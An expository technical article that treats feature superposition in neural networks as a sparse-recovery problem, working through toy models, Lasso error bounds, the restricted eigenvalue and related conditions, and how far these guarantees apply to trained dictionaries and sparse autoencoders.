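# Sparse-recovery guarantees as a model of feature superposition: which assumptions hold for trained networks

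## Superposition and sparse recovery: the two problems side by side

For each input, such as a sentence, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, its activation vector h. Each entry is a neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width d, which runs into the thousands in large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. One basic task is to find which properties of the input they can read off h, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. These properties are called features.

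Identifying features would be easy if each one had its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that takes a large positive value whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

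Under the superposition hypothesis, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which works because only a few features are active on any input. This looks mathematically the same as a problem in statistics, recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Statisticians have proved that such recovery is possible under certain assumptions, but those proofs apply to a trained network only if it satisfies the assumptions.

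### Features as overlapping directions

The modern discussion starts with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), though *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. The first assumption is that a feature is a direction. When feature i has value z_i, the layer adds z_i times a fixed vector a_i to h. The standard example is word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". We would also expect this from the architecture, because a typical layer begins with a linear function of the previous one, so a neuron can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

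With m features the whole picture is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m + remainder = Az + remainder.

The columns of the dictionary A are the feature directions, scaled to unit length. The code z lists the feature values on this input. Its nonzero entries form the support, and the sparsity k is the support's maximum allowed size.

If m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, since at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions. Far more can be nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all stay within ε of zero can grow exponentially in ε²d. The overlap causes interference, meaning that the inner product of a_i with h equals z_i plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps a_i.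 These extra terms may stay small when few features are active.

Polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition, because a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features, each stored along the axis of one neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. They therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while a single decoder still recovers the feature values to a stated tolerance.

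Some researchers now doubt that neurons are so hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that architectural problems and weak tools, rather than superposition, made the late layers of the image model InceptionV1 look incoherent, and reports that ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP blocks (the layers that apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate) are as sparse a set of features as the learned directions that researchers usually use in their place. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise call such neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. However, in a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested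 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

Where neurons really are the features, we can read the features from the neurons without a sparse-recovery theorem. But the finding concerns MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that word embeddings and the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and write to, have no special axes. Rotating these vectors and undoing the rotation in the next weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Whether features overlap in direction there remains an open question, regardless of what is found about MLP neurons.

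### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made some up. Each artificial input is a vector x of feature values. Every entry is zero with probability S and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes x into fewer dimensions as h = Wx and then tries to get it back:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b is a vector of adjustable offsets. The matrix W does the job of the dictionary A, except that its columns may have any length, and x does the job of the code z. Training minimises the squared error, summed over inputs and features, with a weight I_i for the importance of each feature:

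L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

In an example with five features and two dimensions, when the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular axes and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features in two antipodal pairs, meaning the two directions in each pair are opposite. At 90 percent, it stores all five as a regular pentagon.

The ReLU is what makes this possible. Without it, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms,

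Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first term falls when a feature gets its own direction, and the second rises with every overlap. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With the ReLU restored and a single feature active at value 1, the overlap term becomes ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)². This is zero whenever the inner product is negative enough, so opposite directions add nothing to it. In a pentagon of unit vectors, a feature at value 1 produces readings of about −0.81 on the two far corners, which the ReLU sets to zero, and 0.31 on the two neighbours, which a negative offset can reduce. Levine calculates that if two neighbours are active together, each reads 1.31 before any offset instead of 1.

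Larger models produced similar shapes. For models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues computed the fraction of a dimension each feature occupies. This fraction is ‖W_i‖² divided by Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to unit length. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which are the fractions for tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms, respectively.

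Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the effect is reliable in the toy setting. Gradient descent can find superposition when the data is built from sparse, independent features, but these results don't show that language models have such features. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the polygons were partly an artifact of the setup.

### The same equation in statistics

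Suppose a geneticist measures one trait and the activity of 20,000 genes in each of 100 patients. The model is y = Xβ + noise, where y holds the 100 trait values, the design matrix X has a row per patient and a column per gene, and β holds the unknown effect of each gene. With 100 equations and 20,000 unknowns, infinitely many β fit the data perfectly. But if only ten genes affect the trait, most of those solutions have too many nonzero entries to be the true β, and a method that looks for a sparse solution may find the true one.

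The theory of compressed sensing and sparse regression gives conditions under which sparse recovery succeeds. In one version, which Levine states for noiseless data, the method picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit the data exactly. This recovers the true sparse vector if the matrix roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors, which is called the restricted isometry property. The restricted eigenvalue condition is a related requirement on a cone of possible errors. A matrix with random Gaussian entries has the restricted isometry property with high probability once the number of observations exceeds some constant times k log(m/k). This threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates m, which makes the theory tempting for interpretability.

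The translation goes term by term:

| Sparse regression | Network layer |
|---|---|
| One observation (a patient) | One neuron, an entry of h |
| Number of observations | Width d |
| Candidate variable (a gene) | Feature |
| Design matrix | Dictionary A |
| Column of the design matrix | Feature direction a_i |
| Coefficient vector | Code z of one input |
| Noise | Whatever the features leave unexplained |

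The first row is easy to misread. Each input to the network is an entire regression problem rather than one observation. It has its own coefficient vector, and the d neurons are its observations. A geneticist who is short of data can recruit more patients, but running a million more texts through a trained network yields a million more regressions, each still with only d observations. These regressions all share the same design matrix.

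The two problems differ in what is known about the design matrix. The geneticist has X, and an engineer who builds a compressed-sensing device may even have drawn its measurement matrix at random, so that the required property holds with high probability and nobody has to check it. Someone interpreting a network isn't given the feature directions along with the weights, as Levine stresses, and can't rely on the same probabilistic guarantee, because training is not a random draw.

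The toy model shows how much the second point can matter. Elhage and colleagues expected from compressed sensing that W would be "almost orthonormal", but in an antipodal pair a₁ = −a₂. A code with only these two features active, both at value 1, therefore produces h = 0, the same as a code with nothing active. No theorem that requires sparse vectors to keep their length can cover such a dictionary. The toy network does well anyway because its feature values are never negative and the two features are rarely active together.

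The theorem also assumes that k stays fixed as m grows, whereas in the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features raises the expected number of active ones. Elhage and colleagues rework the bound for this case and find that the number of recoverable features grows at most linearly with the width, at a rate that rises with sparsity. The exponential count of near-perpendicular directions is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a layer can hold.

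### Two tools: probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests for a feature chosen in advance. Levine uses incomplete sentences such as "The keys on the table …". The researcher takes the activation h at the last word and looks for a vector v and a threshold c such that v · h > c whenever the subject is plural. Finding v requires labelled examples. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries information about grammatical number that one inner product can extract. The vector v may differ from the feature direction a_i, because a good readout may tilt away from a_i to avoid interference from other features. Success also doesn't prove that the network uses the information, since testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

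A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a limited number of directions. In a common version it computes

ẑ = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b))),

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and then uses Âẑ to approximate h. Other versions leave k free and penalise the sum of the entries of ẑ instead. Training adjusts the encoder W_enc and the learned dictionary Â together to make the rebuilding error small. In the statistician's terms, an SAE estimates the design matrix and the coefficients at once, and it gets the coefficients from a single pass through W_enc, without solving an optimisation problem for each input. A small error means that Â describes the activations economically. Whether its columns are the directions that the network itself uses is a separate question.

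### A running example

We can try the theorems on the settings of the largest SAE in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026): a width of d = 4,096, a dictionary of m = 131,072 directions and k = 128 active features. The SAE was trained on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turns a text into a single vector. The dictionary has 32 directions for every dimension, and one direction in 1,024 is active on a given text.

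With the natural logarithm, k log(m/k) is about 890, and d is more than four times that. This looks promising, but the bound leaves out a constant and applies to random matrices.

Only one input to the calculation, d, is a property of the network. Peng and colleagues chose m and k, and they note that the true number of features is unknown and probably very large. They trained nine SAEs on the same vectors, with sizes from 512 to 131,072, and set k to 32 for the smallest and 128 for the largest. The example has at most 128 active features because TopK imposes that limit.

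### What to ask before citing a guarantee

To compare recovery claims at all, Shi and colleagues advise, one should first fix the distribution of the feature values, the accuracy required and the kind of decoder. Applying a theorem to a particular layer takes somewhat more:

- Which condition on the dictionary does the theorem need, and which errors does it then rule out?
- How do the feature values get read out of h? A result for an optimisation method does not carry over to a single inner product, or to an inner product followed by a ReLU.
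- Has anyone checked the condition on these feature directions, or only on a random matrix of the same size?
- Is k a ceiling that holds on every input, or an average? Which features tend to be active together?
- How big is the remainder, and is it noise or simply more features that the dictionary lacks?
- If the directions came out of an SAE, what guarantees that the learning step found the right ones?
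- Does the SAE's encoder recover the code as well as the algorithm in the theorem would?
- Is each feature really a single direction, and does anything later in the network depend on it?

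## The restricted eigenvalue condition and what it guarantees

If a dictionary A has more columns than rows, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Av = 0. Adding such a v to a code changes the feature values but leaves the activation vector h unchanged, so no decoder can recover every code. Recovery proofs therefore show that a particular decoder's errors all lie in a restricted set, and assume that A does not shrink any error in that set too much. For the Lasso, this assumption is the restricted eigenvalue condition.

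### Deriving the error bound

Write h = Az + w, where z is the true code, S is its support with at most k features, and w is the remainder, which the theory treats as noise. The Lasso returns the code ẑ that minimises

½‖h − Aẑ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁.

Here ‖·‖ is ordinary length, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and λ is a penalty the analyst chooses. The derivation requires λ ≥ 2 max |a_i · w|, which is twice the largest absolute correlation between the noise w and any feature direction a_i. Let δ = ẑ − z be the error, with δ_S its entries on the support and δ_off the rest.

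Since ẑ minimises the objective, it scores no worse than the true code does:

½‖w − Aδ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁ ≤ ½‖w‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Expanding the square and rearranging gives

½‖Aδ‖² ≤ w · Aδ + λ(‖z‖₁ − ‖ẑ‖₁).

We can bound both terms on the right. The first is the sum of δ_i (a_i · w) over all features, which is at most (λ/2)‖δ‖₁ by the choice of λ. For the second, z is zero off the support, so every entry of δ_off adds its full size to ‖ẑ‖₁, while the entries of δ_S can reduce ‖ẑ‖₁ by at most ‖δ_S‖₁. Hence ‖z‖₁ − ‖ẑ‖₁ ≤ ‖δ_S‖₁ − ‖δ_off‖₁, and altogether

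½‖Aδ‖² ≤ (3λ/2)‖δ_S‖₁ − (λ/2)‖δ_off‖₁.

The left side can't be negative, so ‖δ_off‖₁ ≤ 3‖δ_S‖₁, which defines the error cone. The Lasso can assign a lot of false activity to inactive features only if its error on the active features is also large.

So far the argument has used nothing about A. The restricted eigenvalue condition now enters: ‖Aδ‖ ≥ κ‖δ‖ for every δ in the cone, with κ above zero. Dropping the negative term and using the standard inequality ‖δ_S‖₁ ≤ √k ‖δ_S‖, we get

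κ²‖δ‖² ≤ ‖Aδ‖² ≤ 3λ√k ‖δ‖, and therefore ‖δ‖ ≤ 3λ√k/κ².

Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008) formulated the condition and proved bounds of this form in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*. Values of κ from different papers are not directly comparable. Bickel and colleagues divide ‖Aδ‖ by the length of δ on the support alone. When they bound the whole error, they use its length on the support plus the largest entries off it. With k such extra entries, their κ is at least as large as the one above, and the constant in their bound is 16 instead of 3. In *Restricted Eigenvalue from Stable Rank with Applications to Sparse Linear Regression*, Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson (2018) write ξ for what is κ² here and leave the ½ out of the objective. They still require λ to be twice the noise correlation, but without the ½ the derivation requires λ to be four times the noise correlation.

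The factor of 3 in the cone comes from the factor of 2 in the choice of λ. Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, show more generally that if λ is t times the largest noise correlation, the cone factor is (t + 1)/(t − 1). Increasing λ narrows the cone by moving this factor towards 1, its value without noise, but raises the error bound in proportion to λ.

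### What the bound amounts to

If the remainder in the running example (d = 4,096, m = 131,072, k = 128) is Gaussian with the same variance in every neuron, its largest correlation with any of the m directions is about √(2 ln m), or 4.9 standard deviations, and its length is about √d, or 64 standard deviations. Setting λ to twice that correlation makes the bound roughly 5.2‖w‖/κ².

If the features leave a tenth of the length of h unexplained, the theorem bounds the error at about half the length of h when κ = 1, the largest value possible for unit-length directions, and at about twice the length of h when κ = ½. When A roughly preserves the length of the code, a decoder that always outputs "no features active" has an error of about the length of h, so the bound at κ = ½ guarantees nothing useful. The Lasso may still do much better than its bound. Gaussian noise is a favourable case, since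 a remainder that consists of missing features can line up with particular directions and require a larger λ.

Bickel and colleagues define κ as a minimum over all supports of size k, so a few pairs of nearly parallel directions can make it small. Their example uses step functions that switch off at M closely spaced points. Neighbouring functions are almost identical, so their difference is close to zero and κ² is at most of order 1/M. A large dictionary with several near-copies of one feature would also have a small κ. However, the derivation for one input uses only the cone around that input's own support, and Bickel and colleagues show that their bounds still hold if the condition is met just for the supports that matter. In a layer, we could require the condition only for combinations of features that actually occur. Near-copies would then weaken the guarantee mainly for inputs on which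 one of them is active.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how inaccurate the condition can be. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue as unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has inner product −½, so the coherence is ½. The vectors sum to zero, so the kernel is the line spanned by (1, 1, 1).

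Suppose only red is active, at value 1, and there is no noise. The codes (1 + t, t, t) all produce the same activation vector, and basis pursuit returns the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns the right code. By symmetry, it recovers any code with one active feature.

The restricted eigenvalue condition with factor 3 still fails. For a support of one feature, the vector (1, 1, 1) has mass 1 on the support and mass 2 off it. Since 2 is less than 3, the vector lies in the error cone, and A sends it to zero. So κ = 0 and the theorem gives no bound. With factor 1, the vector lies outside the cone, and κ is 1/√6, about 0.41.

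The Lasso can still work here when there is noise. The cone excludes (1, 1, 1) whenever its factor is below 2, which by the relation above happens once λ is more than three times the noise correlation. If the condition fails at factor 3, the proof may still work with a larger λ, which is worth checking before concluding that a dictionary is unusable.

With two active features, ordinary basis pursuit can fail. The code (1, 1, 0) produces the same activation vector as (0, 0, −1), and basis pursuit returns the second because its absolute values have the smaller sum. If feature values cannot be negative, as in the toy model, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t at least zero, and the true code has the smallest sum. The same argument covers every nonnegative code with at most two active features. In the colour picture, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point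 of the plane, and limiting colours to at most two active features rules out the salmon.

The general conditions below do not assume that codes are nonnegative, so a dictionary can fail all of them and still allow recovery of the codes that a ReLU network produces.

### How the conditions compare

The literature contains many conditions on A, which lead to different kinds of success.

| Condition | Requirement on A | Result |
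|---|---|---|
| Small coherence | All overlaps between directions are below 1/(7k) | Implies the restricted eigenvalue condition with factor 3 |
| Restricted isometry property (RIP), order 2k | The squared length of every 2k-sparse vector changes by a small fraction at most | Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code |
| Restricted eigenvalue | A shrinks no vector in the error cone below κ times its length | The Lasso's code is close to the true one |
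| Null space property, order k | Every nonzero kernel vector has more mass off any k entries than on them | Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code |
| Sparse eigenvalue (lower RIP), order 2k | A sends no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero | At most one k-sparse code fits h |
| Compatibility | Like restricted eigenvalue, but measures the error on the support by its sum of absolute values | The Lasso rebuilds Az well, with small total absolute error in the code |
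| Irrepresentable | Regressing any inactive direction on the active ones gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1 | The noiseless Lasso activates no false features |

Small coherence implies the restricted eigenvalue condition, as does RIP with a small enough distortion. The restricted eigenvalue condition implies the null space property, which implies the sparse eigenvalue condition. Compatibility follows from either the restricted eigenvalue condition or the uniform irrepresentable condition in the table. The size of the gaps between these conditions matters a great deal at the scale of a network.

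Coherence is the only condition in the chain that one can check by comparing pairs of directions. Bickel and colleagues prove that coherence below 1/((1 + 2c)k) gives the restricted eigenvalue condition with cone factor c. For the Lasso this threshold is 1/(7k), or about 0.0011 with 128 active features. But the Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues state, puts the coherence of any m unit vectors in d dimensions at or above √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is 0.0154 for the running example. So coherence can establish the restricted eigenvalue condition for at most nine active features, however well training arranged the directions. At k = 128 it fails to do so for every dictionary of this size, including those that satisfy the weaker conditions.

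The null space property is necessary and sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse code, an earlier result that Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010) restate in *Restricted Eigenvalue Properties for Correlated Gaussian Designs*. For a single finite matrix, it is equivalent to a restricted eigenvalue condition with factor 1 and some positive κ, however small. The size of κ does not affect noiseless recovery, but it controls how much A magnifies noise.

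The sparse eigenvalue condition guarantees only that a sparse code is unique. Two different k-sparse codes with the same activation vector would differ by a 2k-sparse kernel vector, which the condition rules out. Finding the sparse code may still require a search through possible supports, since basis pursuit can miss it. For instance, five unit vectors in four dimensions can satisfy 2a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ = 0 with any four of them independent. If features 1 and 2 are active at value 1, no other code with at most two active features gives the same activation vector. But setting features 3, 4 and 5 to −½ and the others to zero also gives that vector, and basis pursuit selects this code because its absolute values sum to 1.5 rather than 2.

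Levine quotes the sharp version of the RIP theorem, which guarantees exact recovery of every k-sparse code when A changes the squared length of 2k-sparse vectors by a fraction below 1/√2. RIP limits how much A can stretch or shrink a vector, but the Lasso proof doesn't need the limit on stretching. Van de Geer and Bühlmann illustrate this with directions that all have the same positive inner product ρ, as they would if they all leaned towards a common vector. A sum of many such directions is much longer than RIP permits. With 256 active features, the distortion reaches 1 when ρ is 1/255. But the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products is 1 − ρ, so when ρ is small A doesn't shrink any vector much, and κ² is at least 1 − ρ. Their example has at least as many dimensions as features, but the theorems on correlated designs below extend it to fewer dimensions.

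The compatibility condition is enough for good reconstruction, but it allows larger errors in individual feature values than the restricted eigenvalue condition does. In one of van de Geer and Bühlmann's examples, two active directions are nearly parallel and the others are perpendicular. With k = 128 in their formula, an inner product of 0.976 between the two gives a squared restricted eigenvalue of 0.024, while the squared compatibility constant stays above 0.5. The Lasso may then split the activity between the two features in the wrong proportion with little effect on Az. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, make the related point that an estimate far from the true code can still predict well. A decoder that rebuilds activation vectors accurately may therefore still get the feature values wrong.

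Interpretability researchers often care most about which features were active (the support), and a small error in the code doesn't directly show that the Lasso identified them correctly. Bickel and colleagues bound the number of features the Lasso activates by 64φk/κ², where φ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Since φ is at least m/d, or 32 in the running example, the bound is at least 262,144 features, which is uninformative because the dictionary has only 131,072.

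The irrepresentable condition gives the correct support if the active values are large enough, and van de Geer and Bühlmann show that it is essentially necessary for recovering it. The condition is also easy to violate. Suppose the 128 active directions are mutually perpendicular and one inactive direction has the same inner product with each. The regression coefficients sum to more than 1 when that inner product exceeds 1/128, or 0.0078, even though A barely shrinks any combination of these directions. Typical inner products between random directions in 4,096 dimensions are about 0.016. A random dictionary of this size therefore fails the condition if it must hold for every choice of signs of the active values, although the overlaps mostly cancel for a typical choice.

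A tight restricted eigenvalue bound also gives a simpler way to find the support. If every entry of ẑ is within B of its true value and every active feature exceeds 2B in absolute value, setting entries of size B or less to zero leaves exactly the right features. For this to work in the running example, B would have to be far smaller than the bounds calculated above.

### Recovering one fixed code

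The null space property concerns all k-sparse codes at once. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2010) gives a condition for basis pursuit to recover one given code z. The condition uses the descent cone at z, the set of directions in which a small enough step from z does not increase the sum of absolute values. Basis pursuit returns z as its only solution exactly when the kernel of A meets this cone only at the origin. If the kernel contained a nonzero direction in the cone, a small step along it would yield another code that fits h equally well and whose sum is no larger.

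In the noisy case, suppose the remainder has length at most η and A multiplies the length of every vector in the descent cone by at least ε. The decoder picks the code with the smallest sum among those that A maps to within η of h, so its error δ lies in the cone. The true code and the estimate both fit h to within η, so ‖Aδ‖ is at most 2η and ‖δ‖ is at most 2η/ε.

For a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the size of the descent cone to calculate how many measurements are enough for recovery. One fixed k-sparse code is likely to be recovered once the width, which is the number of measurements here, exceeds about 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4. This formula supplies the constant missing from the rough figure of 890 in the previous section. For 128 active features out of 131,072, it gives about 1,935, less than half the width of 4,096. At that width, their probability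 bound puts the chance of failure at most at about e⁻²⁰⁰.

This calculation requires fixing the code before drawing the dictionary. Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on which features are active and on their signs, and there are about e¹¹⁰⁰ such patterns with 128 active features. Summing a failure probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ over all of them gives a bound far above 1, which doesn't show that one dictionary works for every pattern. A network encounters only a tiny fraction of the patterns, so this might not matter much if its codes were independent of its dictionary. But the same training data shapes both, as in the toy model. The calculation is a useful benchmark for how well a random dictionary of this size could recover a typical code, but it doesn't guarantee recovery with a trained dictionary.

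### Random dictionaries with correlated directions

The Lasso bound is deterministic. It holds for any matrix with a positive κ and any remainder that λ is large enough to cover. Statisticians use probability to prove that a random matrix is likely to have a positive κ, or that λ is likely to be large enough. A trained dictionary may therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions even though training is not a random draw.

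Independent entries are an unrealistic assumption even in statistics. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of predicting heart disease from diet and exercise, which one would expect to be correlated. They draw each row of the matrix independently from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, so the columns can be correlated. With high probability, every vector v then satisfies

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ ¼‖Σ^½ v‖ − 9ρ √(ln m / n) ‖v‖₁,

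where n is the number of rows and ρ² is the largest variance on the diagonal of Σ. In the error cone ‖v‖₁ is at most 4√k‖v‖. So if Σ satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition and n is large enough compared with k ln m, the first term wins and the random matrix satisfies the condition too. The result covers cases where RIP fails, and Σ may even be singular.

Since each row stands for a neuron, the theorem allows feature directions to overlap systematically but assumes the neurons are independent draws from one distribution. It does not cover training, which adjusts all the neurons together.

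Rudelson and Zhou (2011), in *Reconstruction from anisotropic random measurements*, separate the geometry from the probability more cleanly. They consider a product ΨB, where B is a fixed matrix that satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition with a cone factor three times the one they want for the product. They first show, without using probability, that the product satisfies the condition if Ψ almost preserves the lengths of the vectors that B produces from sparse inputs. They then prove that Ψ is likely to have this property when its rows are independent and have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, and they treat rows with bounded but dependent entries separately. Their method still requires independent rows, but the rows need not be Gaussian, and for light-tailed rows it reduces the number of rows required from order k ln m to order k ln(m/k).

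The constants in these theorems are too large to use at network scale. Even in the easiest case, uncorrelated directions of unit variance, the right side of Raskutti and colleagues' inequality stays positive on the error cone only if n exceeds 20,736 k ln m, about 31 million neurons for the running example. They note that their constants could easily be improved, and the figure of 1,935 for one fixed code suggests that the constants are much larger than necessary. Rudelson and Zhou's explicit requirement starts from 2,000k, or 256,000 neurons, before its other factors. Both theorems still establish how the required width grows with k and m.

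The value of κ also matters because the Lasso error bound contains a factor of 1/κ². *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) gives the lower bound κ ≥ 1/(8√M) for Gaussian rows when all the eigenvalues of Σ lie between 1/M and M. Even with M = 1, the lower bound is 1/8, and using that value for κ makes the factor 64.

### Certifying a given dictionary

If theorems about random matrices don't apply, we could try to compute κ for the dictionary itself, but this is intractable in general. Dobriban and Fan (2013), in *Regularity Properties for Sparse Regression*, proved that checking the restricted eigenvalue and compatibility conditions is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can handle every matrix unless P equals NP. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved the same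 for computing the best constants in RIP and the null space property. They also showed that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, on which the sparse eigenvalue condition depends. Coherence is easy to compute but, as we saw, useless for the running example.

These are worst-case results, and a particular dictionary might be easy. They also don't rule out a one-sided test: finding a single vector in the error cone that A sends close to zero is enough to show that κ is small, although a long search that finds no such vector doesn't prove that κ is large. For statisticians who can modify their data, Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson multiply a given matrix by a random one and guarantee the restricted eigenvalue condition for the product, provided the original has a simple property that is easy to check. But this changes the matrix, so it can't certify the dictionary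 of a trained network.

Certifying one support at a time is much easier. Van de Geer and Bühlmann, using an argument by Candès and Tao, show that basis pursuit recovers a noiseless code exactly if there is a vector g with two properties: its inner product with each active direction equals the sign of that feature's value, and its inner product with every inactive direction is strictly between −1 and 1. A natural candidate is the linear combination of active directions that has the first property. Finding it requires solving one linear system with k unknowns, and checking the second property requires computing its inner product with each inactive direction. If the second property also holds, basis pursuit recovers every noiseless code with that support and those signs, whatever the size of the feature values.

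For nonnegative codes, the lower limit of −1 is unnecessary. In the colour example with red and green active, the candidate g points directly away from blue and has length 2. Its inner products are 1 with red, 1 with green and −2 with blue, so it fails the test for signed codes but passes the one for nonnegative codes. This matches what basis pursuit does in each case. A researcher could run this test on thousands of supports from real inputs, but it would only establish noiseless recovery by basis pursuit for the supplied dictionary.

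## Published ways to state superposition as a recovery condition

Nearly all formal models of superposition start from h = Az, where the code z is sparse. They differ in what they require of the dictionary A, and some require nothing. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously", referring to compressed sensing and the related theory of frames, but compressed sensing has several conditions that guarantee different things. None of the formulations below uses the restricted eigenvalue condition by name, so a version of the hypothesis based on it adapts related conditions rather than following an established definition.

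### Room for directions, and average accuracy

The weakest formulations show only that many directions fit in the space. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) appeals to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives the exponential count of near-perpendicular directions. The lemma doesn't establish whether the terms of a sum of such directions can be recovered. For example, the previous section's three directions at 120 degrees to each other are as spread out as possible, but Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish an input with all three equally active from one with none active.

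Their definition therefore also requires recovery to a stated tolerance, which they measure with R², the share of the variance in a feature's value that the decoder explains. Their smallest example stores two features in one dimension as a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active, so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01.

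This dictionary maps the code (1, 1) to zero, but the definition still accepts it because that code is rare. Average-case definitions like this one depend on the distribution of the codes, so their conclusions may not hold if the inputs change and the two features are active together more often.

Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing to put an upper bound on how many features a given width can support. Staying within this bound is necessary for recovery but does not guarantee it.

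Levine uses the restricted isometry property (RIP), which is sufficient for recovery by basis pursuit. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also uses RIP to guarantee lossless reconstruction, and adds that recovery becomes sensitive to noise when feature directions are very similar. In the noiseless theorem, overlap between feature directions does not prevent exact recovery as long as RIP holds.

### From a trained network to a linear map

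The models so far assume that h = Az. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) try to derive this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Suppose a nonlinear function g generates an image from hidden variables z, such as which objects are present, and the network maps the image to activations h through another nonlinear function f. We can see that g is nonlinear because adding the pixels of two photographs gives a blurry mixture rather than a scene with both objects. They propose that f undoes g well enough to make the combined map from z to h linear.

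As evidence, they added a vision transformer's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was closer than a baseline computed from the separate pictures (p < 10⁻⁵). The same test on raw pixels showed no significant effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples can show that activations are roughly additive for a few pairs of objects, but not that one linear map covers every combination of features.

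The framework has three steps:

1. A theorem by Reizinger and colleagues gives the linear map. It assumes that the data come from a particular process organised around clusters, and that a continuous encoder and a linear classifier together reach the global minimum of the classification loss.
2. Sparse coding inverts the map. Since A is unknown, the method alternates between solving a Lasso problem for the codes and refitting a dictionary with unit-length columns.
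3. Tests of interpretability stand in for a comparison with the true features, which nobody has. In one such test, people have to pick the odd word out of a list such as "one, two, three, elephant".

The first two steps make conflicting assumptions. The theorem assumes that h has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, while superposition means that it has fewer. If the dimensions matched and A were invertible, anyone who knew A could invert it to recover the code, however many features were active. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, where they are typically dense, but sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. So the derivation doesn't yet cover the case that needs sparse recovery, where h = Az remains an assumption.

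For the second step, Klindt and colleagues require the width to exceed some constant times k log(m/k), which is the bound for random matrices. They leave out the constant when they plot this bound for real model sizes. The bound also doesn't give a property of A that someone could check for a particular layer.

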